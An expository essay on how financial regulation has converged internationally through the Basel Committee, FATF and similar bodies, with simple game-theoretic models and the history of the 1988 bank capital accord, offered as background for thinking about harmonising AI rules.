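# Whether financial regulation converges internationally, and what that history suggests for harmonising AI rules

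## What does it mean for financial rules to converge, and who writes the shared ones?

Financial regulation is the set of rules that governments impose on banks, insurers, stock exchanges and companies that raise money from the public. National parliaments and agencies write nearly all of these rules, national supervisors enforce them and national courts hear the disputes. But the business they govern has long crossed borders. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) puts cross-border trading in bonds and shares among the G7 economies, excluding the United Kingdom, at less than 10 percent of GDP in 1980 and more than 140 percent in 1995. Since the 1970s, national regulators have responded by writing common standards for bank capital, money laundering, accounting and much else. The history of those standards bears on whether national rules for artificial intelligence could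 also converge, and by what means.

### Convergence, harmonisation and recognition

Convergence means that national rules become more alike over time, whatever the cause. Harmonisation is deliberate convergence, achieved by agreeing on a common rule or imposing one. Under recognition, the rules stay different, but one jurisdiction accepts another's rule as good enough and lets firms do business across the border on that basis. Regulators also call this equivalence, deference or substituted compliance, depending on the country and the market.

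Suppose two countries both require banks to hold 8 dollars of loss-absorbing funds for every 100 dollars of risk-weighted assets. Their rules have converged if each country drew the same lesson from its own banking crisis, or if one copied the other. They have harmonised their rules if their officials agreed on 8 dollars and then each country wrote it into law. Under a third approach, recognition, each country lets the other's banks open branches under their home rules. One country might require 8 dollars and the other 6, with the second applying a stricter test of what counts as loss-absorbing. Banks could then move between the two countries about as easily as if the rules matched, even though the rules have not converged and neither government has had to change its law. Recognition may be enough for a government that mostly wants its firms to have access to a foreign market.

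The literature uses these terms more loosely. Simmons, a political scientist, counts it as harmonisation when a small country copies a large one under market pressure without any negotiation, which is only convergence under the definitions above. Some arrangements are also harmonisation with a little recognition built in. For example, the Basel Committee, the main club of bank supervisors, has a *Charter* that sets out its mandate and working rules. In it, the Committee asks members to put its standards into national law as written. Where a member cannot avoid departing from the text, the Committee asks for the greatest possible equivalence in the standard and its outcome. The Charter also describes the standards as minimum requirements that members may exceed, so all the members could comply in full and still have quite different rules above the minimum.

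### Text, enforcement and result

A claim that financial rules have converged can refer to the text of the law, its enforcement, or its results, and rules can easily converge in one of these senses but not the others. Two countries can have identical banking statutes while one supervisor sends inspectors into every large bank and the other only files the reports that banks send in. Adopting a rule in law without enforcing it is called paper compliance. Even equal enforcement can produce different results, because a rule may leave firms room to decide how it applies to them.

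A shared international standard for bank capital did not produce comparable numbers across banks. The central number is the capital ratio (a bank's loss-absorbing funds divided by its assets, each weighted by risk), and the standard lets some banks use their own models to calculate the weights. In *History of the Basel Committee*, the Committee reports that its analyses found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. Some of that spread presumably reflects real differences in what the banks owned, but the Committee thought enough of it excessive to tighten the standard in 2017, partly by limiting how far a bank's model could lower its capital requirement.

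Assessments of countries' controls on money laundering make the same distinction. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the rules, sends experts from other countries to examine each national system. According to the Dutch central bank, DNB, a method published in 2013 has the experts rate technical compliance and effectiveness separately. For technical compliance, they measure a country's laws and institutions against the FATF's 40 Recommendations. For effectiveness, they measure the system against 11 results it should produce if it works. A separate effectiveness rating would add little if the experts could infer it from technical compliance.

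So convergence at one level does not prove convergence at the next. A table showing that 100 countries have adopted a standard is evidence only about their laws. Similar practice does not prove similar law either, since banks in two countries with very different laws may hold similar amounts of capital because their creditors insist on it.

### Why finance runs on committees

Governments negotiate trade treaties and belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers them. Simmons observes that finance has no parallel "world capital organization", and that legally binding conventions on finance are rare outside Europe. The shared rules are mostly soft law, meaning international standards that bind no state until the state writes them into its own law. The large exception is the International Monetary Fund, which rests on a treaty but mainly deals with currencies and lending to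 states rather than rules for private banks.

This seems odd. A standard theory in political science holds that states build international institutions to reduce uncertainty and the cost of dealing with one another. Financial transactions are enormous and volatile, so, as Simmons points out, the theory implies that institutions should be stronger in finance than in trade. Brummer (2010), in *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance*, also calls the divergence perplexing, given that officials in the financial forums make only non-binding commitments, through bodies whose legal status is ambiguous.

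Simmons argues that markets and financial products change so quickly that a detailed treaty would be out of date before the signatories had ratified it and passed the laws to carry it out. She adds that the work is highly technical. Small groups of national regulators or supervisors have instead worked briefly and intensively on narrow questions and produced non-binding agreements.

The record supports only part of this. Committees of regulators can be slow to write rules. The Basel Committee proposed a replacement for its 1988 capital standard in June 1999 and published it in June 2004, after what it describes as almost six years of preparation. Committees do save time later, when rules need amending. The Basel Committee amended the 1988 standard in 1991, in 1995 and twice in 1996, without having to wait for parliaments to ratify an amended treaty. For rules that need frequent amendment,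 that is an advantage, and probably a bigger one than speed in reaching the original agreement.

Who writes the standards also matters. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* stresses that the Committee consists of officials from technocratic authorities, not government representatives. These officials have similar training and deal with the same problems, which helps them agree, but they cannot commit their legislatures to anything. Under its Charter, the Committee has no formal supranational authority, and it makes decisions by consensus that have no legal force. Members do commit to putting the standards into domestic rules by an agreed date and to having their implementation reviewed. Since 2012 the Committee has tracked whether members adopted its post-crisis standards on time and how far the national versions deviate from them. It reports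 that many jurisdictions brought their rules closer to the standards during the reviews.

Simmons also offers a less flattering explanation, which is power. The United States and the United Kingdom dominated finance so thoroughly in the 1980s and 1990s that much of the supposed cooperation was other countries adjusting to decisions already made in Washington or London. A jurisdiction that dominant has limited use for a strong treaty organisation in which others could outvote it. By Simmons's count, American or British officials chaired the Basel Committee for nineteen of roughly its first twenty-seven years. The chair, at least, has since passed to other countries. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists Spanish, Dutch and Swedish central bankers as chairs for the whole period from 2003 to 2024.

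### The bodies and their powers

Six bodies write or coordinate most of the shared rules. The Basel Committee covers banks. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of share and bond markets. IOSCO says its members oversee more than 95 percent of the world's securities markets, and the trade magazine The Accountant puts its membership at 238. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) brings together insurance supervisors, whose jurisdictions account for 97 percent of the world's insurance premiums, according to the IAIS's *What we do*.

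The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 as a temporary group, and the FATF then repeatedly extended its own mandate. It now lists 38 member countries and territories. FATF Platform's *FATF Explained* also counts two regional organisations as members, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Nine associated regional bodies spread the FATF's rules to most of the rest of the world.

Accounting is the exception because its standard-setter is private. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a panel of independent experts appointed by the trustees of the IFRS Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation. A monitoring board links the trustees to public authorities. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the other standard-setters and watches for risks that fall between their remits. It describes its decisions as not legally binding. IRMI's *Financial Stability Board*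 lists the FSB's members as national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, and groups of regulators.

| Body | Founded | Members | What it writes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 1974 | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Capital and liquidity standards for banks; principles for supervising them | None in law; members promise to adopt the standards and accept reviews |
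| IOSCO | 1983 | Securities regulators from some 130 jurisdictions, plus exchanges and other affiliates | Standards for securities markets | None in law; promotes adherence, trains regulators |
| IAIS | 1994 | Insurance supervisors from over 200 jurisdictions | Principles, standards and guidance for insurance supervision | None in law; membership is voluntary, and it supports and assesses adoption |
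| FATF | 1989 | 38 countries and territories (Russia suspended) and two regional organisations | 40 Recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing | None in law; grades countries and publishes two lists of those with serious weaknesses |
| IASB, under the IFRS Foundation | 2001 | Independent experts | IFRS Accounting Standards | None of its own; more than 140 jurisdictions require its standards |
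| FSB | 2009 (as a Forum, 1999) | Authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international institutions, standard-setters | Policy recommendations across all sectors | "Moral suasion and peer pressure", with peer reviews |

No body in the table can make a law, fine a bank or overrule a minister, but their practical force varies a lot. The FATF publicly names countries in its lists, while the IASB relies on others to require its standards.

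Far fewer jurisdictions also write the standards than use them. The Basel Committee has members from 28 jurisdictions, but it reports that virtually all countries with internationally active banks introduced its 1988 standard. Non-members can comment on drafts, and some of their supervisors join the discussion through a consultative group, but they have no part in the consensus that settles the text. IOSCO and the IAIS have much broader memberships, so "small committee" describes Basel and the FATF better.

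Politics also affects who can take part in this technical work. The Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Basel Committee, has suspended the Russian central bank's access to its meetings and services, and the FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023.

Two crises account for the bodies at either end of this history:

- **Herstatt, 1974.** The failure of this medium-sized German bank brought the New York interbank market to a standstill, as Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany* recounts, and the central bank governors of the Group of Ten set up the Basel Committee at the end of that year.
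- **The crisis of 2008.** At their London summit on 2 April 2009 the G20 leaders called for a Financial Stability Board with a stronger institutional basis than the Forum it replaced, as the FSB records in its original charter, and the Basel Committee enlarged its membership in the same year.

Arner and Taylor (2009) wrote in *The Global Financial Crisis and the Financial Stability Board*, during the 2008 crisis, that a lack of international coordination was by no means at its heart, even as governments kept calling for more of it. A crisis can create the will to build an institution even when the problem that institution solves had little to do with the crisis.

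### Why compare finance with AI

Four features of finance pushed its regulators towards shared rules, and a case can be made that AI has a version of each.

Financial firms can move business between countries. Simmons notes that regulators dislike rules that raise costs for their own firms or send business to a laxer country. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can also choose, within limits, where to train a model and where to offer it first. Harm also crosses borders. A weak bank can pass its losses to foreign banks that lent to it, and people can misuse a model in countries whose regulators had no say in how its developer tested it.

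Financial and AI rules are both technical. It takes specialists to decide how to weight a loan for risk, and also to decide what counts as a dangerous AI capability or which test would detect it. AI products may also change faster than a treaty could. In both fields, national governments hold the power to enforce the rules, though in Europe the European Union holds part of it. Domestic authorities have to write any international agreement into law, hire inspectors and be willing to act against a company that may be among the country's most valuable.

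## Why would a country adopt another country's financial rule?

When a government tightens its banking rules, its banks must hold more capital or turn away some customers, and part of their business can move to a country with looser rules. A pessimistic theory of financial regulation predicts that regulators competing for this business will loosen their rules in turn, in a race to the bottom, until national rules converge on a weak standard.

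### Two equal regulators

*Convergence within National Diversity* (Lütz, 2003) links this kind of competition to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two countries of similar size, A and B, each choose between strict and lax bank rules. The scores below are invented and combine the safety of a country's banks with the business those banks win. Country A's score comes first.

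| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A lax** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 5 by being lax and 4 by being strict, because banks move to A while B's rules keep most of the region safe. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict, because a strict A would lose business and still suffer when B's banks failed. So A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 if both were strict, even if neither regulator wants weak rules.

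A mutual promise to stay strict does not change the scores, so each country still gains by breaking it. Repeating the game can help. Suppose the two regulators face this choice every year, and each threatens to be lax for good once the other loosens. If A loosens, it gains one point this year but loses two in every later year. A does better by staying strict as long as it values a point in any year at more than a third of a point the year before. But the threat only works if B notices that A has loosened. Countries that comply only on paper may therefore be a bigger danger than countries that openly withdraw, which is a fairly good argument for committees that inspect their members.

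### Does business really move to lighter rules?

Banks do, to some extent, move business to countries with looser rules. Lütz gives the example of European banks that avoided expensive capital reserves in the early 1970s by building up credit in less regulated markets abroad. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) provide the best evidence on the size of the effect in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*. They tracked the loans, securities and other claims that banks from 26 countries, mostly members of the OECD group of rich economies, held in 120 recipient countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared the yearly growth of these claims with three worldwide surveys of bank regulation, controlling for income, distance, shared language, legal institutions and other differences.

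Claims grew faster in countries with lighter rules. Houston and colleagues compared the recipient country that restricted banks' activities least with the one that restricted them most. Growth was 2.61 percentage points a year higher in the less restrictive country when they modelled total inflows, and 2.25 points higher when they modelled pairs of countries. These differences are substantial compared with average growth of 2.89 percent. But growth varied widely, and even the difference between the two ends of the regulatory scale was only about a fifth of the standard deviation (11.32 points).

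Light rules also mattered less than good courts and secure claims. An increase of one standard deviation in creditors' rights was associated with about 6 points of extra growth, compared with 1.23 points for an equal reduction in the transparency of banks' financial statements. Lighter regulation had a stronger effect in advanced economies that protected property and creditors well. Houston and colleagues conclude that lax rules alone are not enough to attract capital. They acknowledge that governments could instead be changing their rules in response to capital flows. Their results held up when they used instrumental variables and when they compared changes in rules with later changes in flows, though neither method fully rules out this possibility.

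Bank takeovers follow a similar pattern. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) examined 916 cross-border deals announced between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets' countries. This could mean that the buyers were escaping their home supervisors, or that lightly supervised banks gained owners answerable to a stricter regulator, which might make those banks safer. Karolyi wrote that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern.

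This shows that regulators have a reason to race to the bottom, but not that they do. Houston and colleagues report that most countries tightened their restrictions on bank activities between the surveys of 1999 and 2006, while money was flowing towards lighter rules. Simmons raises the same objection about bank capital requirements, which generally became tighter. Neither tightening should have happened if the two-regulator game described finance well.

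### A centre that stays strict

Simmons instead assumes that one financial centre dominates the others. When she wrote, the American stock market made up nearly half of the world's stock market value, and about 85 percent of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. She argues that regulators in such a dominant centre choose rules for domestic reasons and will not reverse them even if a smaller country offers looser ones. Smaller countries may still compete with one another by loosening their rules.

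For this to hold in the game, the centre's scores have to change so that it does better with strict rules even when the other country is lax. That is plausible if most of the business it regulates is at home and unlikely to leave. The other country, the follower, then has to decide how to respond to a rule it did not choose and cannot remove.

Suppose the follower scores 4 if it copies the rule and 5 − r − p if it stays lax. Here r is the business it loses through a poor reputation or through losing access to the centre's market, and p is the cost of any political pressure. The follower copies if 4 is greater than 5 − r − p, which is the same as saying:

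r + p > 1

Simmons does not use this formula or these numbers, but they illustrate her argument. The follower copies without being asked if r is 1.5, but if r is 0.3 it copies only under pressure worth more than 0.7. The centre scores 4 when the follower copies and 1 when the follower stays lax, so it should be willing to give up as much as 3 to apply pressure. With a different rule, a lax follower might do the centre almost no harm, and the centre would then have no reason to apply pressure.

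A strict rule in the centre can also make lax rules more profitable elsewhere. Simmons compares this to economic sanctions, which raise the returns for anyone who keeps trading with the target. If most countries require banks to report large cash deposits, customers who want secrecy will pay more to banks in the few that do not. The follower's 5 might then become 7, and r + p would have to exceed 3 before it copied the rule. So the last few holdouts may be the hardest to persuade, even though the centre has more allies by then.

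### Four combinations, four kinds of institution

Simmons combines the follower's incentive to copy with the spillover the centre suffers if the follower doesn't copy. The incentive is roughly r in the formula, and the spillover is the 3 points the centre stands to lose. For each combination, Simmons predicts how harmonisation will come about, if it does, and what an international body will do.

| Incentive to copy | Spillover on the centre | How rules converge | Predicted institution | Simmons's example |
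|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Market pressure, with help from the centre | Broad membership; spreads information and gives technical help | Bank capital |
| Low | High | Political pressure, or not at all | Monitors countries and coordinates punishment | Money laundering |
| High | Low | Market pressure, without central direction | Weak; gives the centre's rule a multilateral appearance | Accounting for public share offerings |
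| Low | Low | Little convergence expected | Minimal | Information sharing among securities regulators |

Weak rules abroad on bank capital and money laundering both threaten the main financial centres, but other countries have more to gain from adopting the centres' capital rules. A bank's trading partners cannot easily see how sound it is, so they treat its home country's rules as evidence. Once the main centres have a clear capital standard, a bank from a country without one looks riskier in every deal it makes. Simmons notes that beyond some level extra capital costs more than the added reputation is worth, so she does not expect an endless race to the top. A bank earns no comparable reward for turning away suspicious deposits, and some countries make good money from secrecy.

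If the spillover comes from a few identifiable countries, the centre can press each of them directly or offer each a deal, without going through an institution. This fails when the harmful business can move. Closing one haven for laundered money sends its customers to the next and lets the remaining havens charge more, so the centre gains little until it has covered nearly all of them. A multilateral body helps because it can collect information that governments would otherwise misreport, and can divide up the burden of punishing a country, which each government would rather leave to the others.

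International bodies should therefore be strongest where countries most want to depart from the shared rule, while a weak body is enough where countries gain by copying it. In accounting, companies that wanted to list their shares in New York had to use American rules, and American regulators lost little if other countries kept their own. Simmons therefore expected no powerful international accounting body.

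A country may copy a financial centre's rule because its other options are worse, even if it wishes the centre had never adopted the rule. Agreement on a common standard is therefore poor evidence that every country gained from it.

### Where the framework fits badly

Simmons admits that information sharing among securities regulators does not fit her framework well. An American regulator investigating fraud may need trading records that only a foreign regulator can obtain. The foreign regulator may refuse because its firms want confidentiality, or because the suspect is a citizen who traded from inside the country. Her framework predicted hardly any harmonisation, because foreign regulators had little incentive to cooperate and she judged that their refusals did limited harm to the United States.

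Securities regulators made many agreements to share information, one pair of regulators at a time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began signing memoranda of understanding on information sharing in 1986. By the end of 1997, American regulators had filed with the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) more than ninety such memoranda and similar agreements, British regulators forty-five and Japanese regulators four. Of the forty-nine countries whose regulators had signed at least one, twenty-one had signed their first with an American regulator. IOSCO played a minor role, as Simmons expected, mostly offering advice and model agreements.

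Simmons now thinks she probably underestimated the harm done by foreign regulators who would not help with fraud cases. She adds that agreements between two regulators take little effort and are largely self-enforcing, because a regulator that ignores requests can expect others to ignore its own. This reciprocity raises r in the formula.

The pattern changed after the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995. Exchanges in Singapore and Osaka each held part of the information that would have revealed its dangerous position, and no single regulator could readily see all of it. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearinghouses and 14 regulatory agencies signed multilateral agreements to share information about their members. Simmons reads this as support for her framework, because regulators chose a multilateral arrangement once they had begun to see a wider danger.

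That reading is reasonable, but if an analyst can revise the size of the spillover after seeing what regulators did, the framework can fit almost any outcome. Simmons recognises that the cost of a spillover is very hard to specify in advance. She also has only one case for each combination, and the same countries dominate in all four. Her cases show that the mechanisms are plausible and probably important, but they are a weak test of the framework.

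### Why a country might not copy even when copying pays

So far the follower has scored 4 for copying, regardless of its own legal system. *An Analytical Framework* (Martino, Nabilou and Pacces, 2025) gives reasons to expect this score to vary between countries. It identifies three frictions that hinder full harmonisation: differences in private law, policy goals and the structure of financial markets.

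Private law matters because financial contracts rest on national rules about property, contract and bankruptcy. In a repo, for example, the borrower hands over securities as collateral for a short-term loan. In Europe, the borrower sells the securities outright and agrees to buy them back. In the United States, the borrower pledges them instead because, according to Martino and colleagues, transferring title would be impractical under New York law. The two arrangements do the same job, but regulators need different legal tools to control them, so a rule written for one would not fit the other.

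Countries can also agree that they need a rule and still disagree about what it should achieve. Deposit insurance reassures savers, but it also lets them stop worrying about how much risk their bank takes. Before the 2008 crisis, the British regulator insured deposits only up to 90 percent of their value, so that depositors had some reason to keep watching their bank. It was giving more weight to market discipline and less to preventing runs, not simply being lax. Partial insurance did not stop bank runs, and Britain changed its approach.

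A rule designed around one country's financial system may be expensive or irrelevant in another. American companies commonly raise money by selling shares and bonds, European companies rely more on banks, and in China both banks and markets have grown under close government direction.

The formula can include frictions like these. If fitting a foreign rule to domestic law, goals and markets lowers the follower's score for copying from 4 to 4 − k, the condition becomes r + p > 1 + k. Differences in k might explain why two countries respond differently to the same outside pressure. The formula also suggests that a country may adopt the part of a standard that fits and leave out the rest.

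Lütz found partial convergence in banking regulation in the United States, Britain and Germany from the 1960s to 2002. At first, American capital requirements depended on which regulator supervised a bank, the Bank of England negotiated individually with a few privileged banks, and German regulators and banking associations agreed uniform standards for about 3,000 banks. The three countries later adopted similar regulatory instruments and ways of setting standards, but the institutions that applied them converged only slightly. The timing and extent of reform depended largely on how many domestic bodies could block it.

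Lütz and Simmons disagree about how much the international negotiations mattered. Lütz traces the shared model to bargaining between governments, which then built it into domestic law. Simmons thinks the dominant centres' decisions had already settled most of the outcome, leaving only minor details to negotiate. Both accounts could be partly right. The centre's market may explain why other countries joined the negotiations, and the bargaining may explain some of what they signed, but neither explains how a national legislature would treat the result.

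Martino and colleagues also identify two main drivers of convergence. One is pressure from industry. Firms that trade across borders pay for every difference between national rules, so their associations lobby for common rules or write standard contracts themselves. This pressure is especially important in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, because the market is global. The other driver is policymakers' concern about spillovers and a race to the bottom, which Martino and colleagues treat mainly as a problem that many governments share. Simmons's account overlaps with theirs here but puts more weight on the dominant centre's power.

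*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Comparative Financial Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) expresses doubt that anyone can determine an optimal level of harmonisation, and it does not assume that more convergence is better. Any mistake in a common rule spreads to every country that adopts it. This risk is largest for new products, where regulators know least, so a country that waits to see how a foreign rule works may be acting sensibly.

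### What if there are two dominant centres?

Simmons treats the United States and the United Kingdom as broadly one bloc. In *All Politics Is Global*, Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, considers several great powers and argues that the outcome depends on whether they agree. Cato Unbound's *How Global Should Government Be* summarises his position as being that if these powers coordinate on a standard, that may be enough to move the rest of the world towards it. Drezner argues that an international organisation cannot make up for a lack of agreement among them.

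Drezner emphasises adjustment costs, which correspond to k in the formula. Suppose two centres have different rules, and a common rule would save each of them 2 points but require one to switch. If switching costs less than 2, the centre that switches still gains, although each would prefer the other to do it. If the cost is between 2 and 4, the centre that keeps its rule could compensate the one that switches. If switching would cost either centre more than 4, the cost exceeds their combined savings, and separate rules are better. Domestic politics can raise the cost. According to Ethics & International Affairs' *Winter 2007 (21.4) Review* (2007), Drezner expects domestic groups that face high costs to work against an agreement between the powers. The review also says that, with only the United States and the EU as great powers, the worst likely outcome is a limited set of rival standards.

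Drezner's *Thickening Global Government* (Cato Unbound, 2007) describes one possible future in which no single organisation has a monopoly on an issue and like-minded states cooperate among themselves. But he argues that cooperation breaks down if the group is too small to solve the problem, or if adjustment is so expensive that every country prefers to go its own way. Group size matters more for bank rules than for accounting standards, because one large financial centre with weak bank rules could damage banks everywhere, whereas rival accounting standards are mostly a nuisance.

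Simmons's framework does not directly cover two rival centres, so any prediction about them extends it. A rival would probably weaken both r and p. A follower that would lose 1.5 by ignoring a single centre might lose only 0.75 if a rival with a different rule accounted for half of its business, which is too little to make it copy the first centre's rule. Too much pressure might push it towards the rival. The United States faced a version of this problem in the late 1980s, when Congress gave the president power to cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American payment-clearing system. The threat achieved little, partly because officials feared that it would encourage foreign alternatives.

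Followers would then probably split by where they do most of their business. Simmons observed such regional clusters in accounting, with Canada close to American rules and New Zealand close to Australian ones. The split should be smaller if one centre's rule is a stricter version of the other's. A bank that holds 10 dollars of capital for every 100 dollars of risk-weighted assets also satisfies a rule asking for 8, so a country with business in both centres could adopt the higher number. It could not satisfy both centres if one required firms to disclose something that the other required them to keep secret.

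An equal rival also weakens Simmons's starting assumption. The dominant centre can stay strict because its business has no comparable place to go. If a second centre is equally attractive, each may fear losing business to the other, and the two would be back in the original game, where both end up lax. Whether this happens depends on how mobile the business is and how much each centre's own weak rules would harm it. If their main risks were domestic, two centres could disagree for years without loosening their rules.

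Martino and colleagues' account suggests that convergence between the same two centres would vary by sector. It is more likely where the same firms operate in both centres and differences between the rules cost them a lot, or where a failure in one centre would quickly reach the other. It is less likely where markets are more national, as with insurance. Martino and colleagues also accept that geopolitics can override these economic reasons. Some convergence, however, does not require the two governments to agree. Parties to derivatives, repo and securities-lending contracts around the world use standard agreements drafted by industry associations, and they most often choose New York or English law to govern them, whatever their own countries' private law provides.

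## How did one bank capital rule spread round the world, and what did it get wrong?

Simmons uses bank capital rules as an example of regulation that other countries had good reason to copy. The international rule began as an agreement between two central banks, and by 1994 most of the world's bank regulators reported using something like it. The rule also gave banks in many of those countries the same reason to buy the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

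### How the capital ratio works

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, much of it from depositors. Capital is the money that a bank does not have to repay, chiefly its shareholders' stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Under Basel I, the Basel Committee's standard of 1988, a bank needed capital worth at least 8 percent of its assets, after multiplying each asset by a weight for its risk. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, gives the main weights as 0 percent for government bonds, 50 percent for home mortgages and 100 percent for company loans. A bank with 100 of each would make this calculation:

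| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| **Total** | **300** | | **150** | **12** |

The bank needs 12 of capital, which is 8 percent of its weighted assets but only 4 percent of everything it owns. The unweighted figure is the leverage ratio, and American regulators set a minimum for it alongside the Basel rule.

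The weights also affect what a bank buys. If this bank replaces its company loans with government bonds, its weighted assets fall from 150 to 50 and it needs only 4 of capital, although it still owns 300 of assets. A low weight therefore works rather like a subsidy, because the bank can hold more assets with the same amount of shareholders' money.

### From two central banks to the G10

In the 1980s, a wave of failures among American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, drew attention to how little capital many lenders had. Banks were taking more risks in foreign and newly deregulated markets while their capital shrank. American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital but worried that a stricter rule would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

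Simmons recounts that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed with the Bank of England on a common definition of capital, a system of risk weights and a formula for each bank's capital requirement. They also counted commitments such as guarantees, which can cost a bank money even though they are not among its assets.

The biggest foreign banks kept more assets in the United States and Britain than in any other foreign country. According to some accounts that Simmons cites, officials in Japan, Germany and France worried that their banks would fall short of the standard in those two countries, which could have lost the banks business there. The G10 immediately began intense negotiations. In December 1987 its central bankers adopted guidelines based on the American and British agreement, which set a minimum level of capital that their international banks had to reach by 1992.

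The Committee issued the accord in July 1988. Its opening sentence gives the aim as "international convergence of supervisory regulations" on the capital of international banks (quoted in Global Network for Advanced Management, *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, 2015). By the end of 1993, the G10's international banks held more capital than the accord required, often much more.

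Prabhakar (2013), in *Varieties of Regulation*, finds that German regulators vigorously opposed the Fed's definition of capital and that the Fed conceded major points because the Committee needed a consensus. Romano lists several doubtful items that members let banks count as core capital, which was supposed to be the most reliable part. Counting deferred tax assets, which are expected savings on future tax bills, helped Japanese banks. French and German banks could count minority stakes in other financial firms, and American banks could count their rights to fees for handling mortgage payments.

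Simmons calls the changes to the American and British framework minor. That seems right for the method, but the definition of capital determines how hard it is to reach 8 percent. Suppose a bank has 100 of weighted assets, 6 of shareholders' money and 2 of deferred tax assets. It meets the requirement if the tax assets count as capital. If they don't, it has to raise another 2 of capital or cut its weighted assets by a quarter.

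### Why did the members agree?

*Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), by the political scientist Ethan Kapstein, emphasised central banks' shared interest in stability. Each wanted safer banks, but none wanted to put its own country's banks at a disadvantage by acting alone. In his account, the crises of the 1980s persuaded central bankers that they had a common problem, and American and British leadership persuaded the others to agree.

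This helps explain how officials who supervised very different banks could settle on one method, but it explains the details less well. According to Romano, mortgages received a low weight partly because influential members feared that their large banks would otherwise lend less for housing. Officials also adjusted the definition of capital to suit the balance sheets of particular members' banks, which they would have had little reason to do if they cared only about stability.

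Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted to shift the cost of regulation to foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. Voters resented public support for banks that had lent heavily to Latin America, so Congress wanted stricter rules. American banks did not want to bear the cost of those rules while losing customers to Japanese rivals that held less capital. A common rule could satisfy both voters and American banks at Japan's expense.

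The United States and Britain made their own deal before they bargained with Japan, which supports this account. But the final definition of capital included an asset important to Japanese banks, and there was no legal penalty for breaking the accord. If American officials mainly wanted to burden Japanese banks, they settled for surprisingly little. Those banks' later troubles are poor evidence either way, because the collapse of Japanese share and property prices in the early 1990s would have hurt them under any capital rule.

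David Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) focuses on the pressures regulators face. Legislators blame a regulator when banks fail and may take away some of its powers, but banks complain to the same legislators when strict rules cost them business. A regulator under both pressures can try to get foreign regulators to adopt the strict rule as well. This fits the Fed's position in the 1980s, when it worried about both falling bank capital and foreign competition.

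Prabhakar argues that the Fed's rivalry with the other American agencies that regulated banks motivated it more than its stated wish for a level playing field. Once it had an international accord, the Fed could make those agencies accept or reject the whole package. This could also explain why the United States demanded equal rules but avoided making them legally binding. A binding agreement would have required the American agencies to cooperate first, whereas the Fed could pursue a non-binding one alone.

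Singer's account seems to best explain why the Fed wanted an international rule, and Prabhakar's seems to explain why it wanted a non-binding one. The size of the American and British markets better explains why the other members accepted the rule. But most of the countries that later adopted the accord took no part in this bargaining.

### How the rule reached countries outside the Committee

Simmons cites a survey of 129 countries by the Bank for International Settlements. By 1994 all of them had some kind of capital requirement, and 92 percent reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Only 23 percent had capital charges for losses from changing market prices, a newer idea. The countries reported their own rules, and Simmons acknowledges that the figures may be exaggerated. The European Union based its Capital Adequacy Directive, which took effect in January 1996, on the G10 guidelines.

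Market pressure probably explains much of the rule's spread. The head of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that, once the G10 had adopted capital requirements, banks from other countries risked looking inferior if their regulators did not follow. Australia was outside the G10, so he was describing pressure on his own country.

Some of Simmons's other examples are weaker evidence for voluntary copying. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the Basel standards came up in the plans of every Asian country that was asking the International Monetary Fund for help. Indonesia set minimum capital ratios of 4 percent for the end of 1998, 8 percent for 1999 and 10 percent for 2000. Reaching 8 percent would cost an estimated 15 percent of GDP, or slightly less. Thailand chose 8.5 percent for its surviving banks. Simmons still considers market pressure far more important than political pressure,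 but the two are hard to separate when a government needs an emergency loan.

Later versions of the standards were longer and more complicated, and even less suited to poor countries. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) reports on a four-year project on eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Committee wrote its standards for complex international banks with trillions of dollars in assets, while many of these countries had small banks that did little business abroad. Developed countries dominated even the Committee's consultative group for non-members.

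Jones finds that reputation was a strong reason to adopt the standards anyway. Large banks wanted foreign investors to trust them, and regulators wanted the respect of their foreign counterparts. Some politicians hoped to attract foreign capital. In January 2016, for example, three days after other governments lifted economic sanctions on Iran, its central bank governor announced that he would move quickly to adopt the latest standards. Foreign companies were interested in Iran but saw its banks as a serious weakness.

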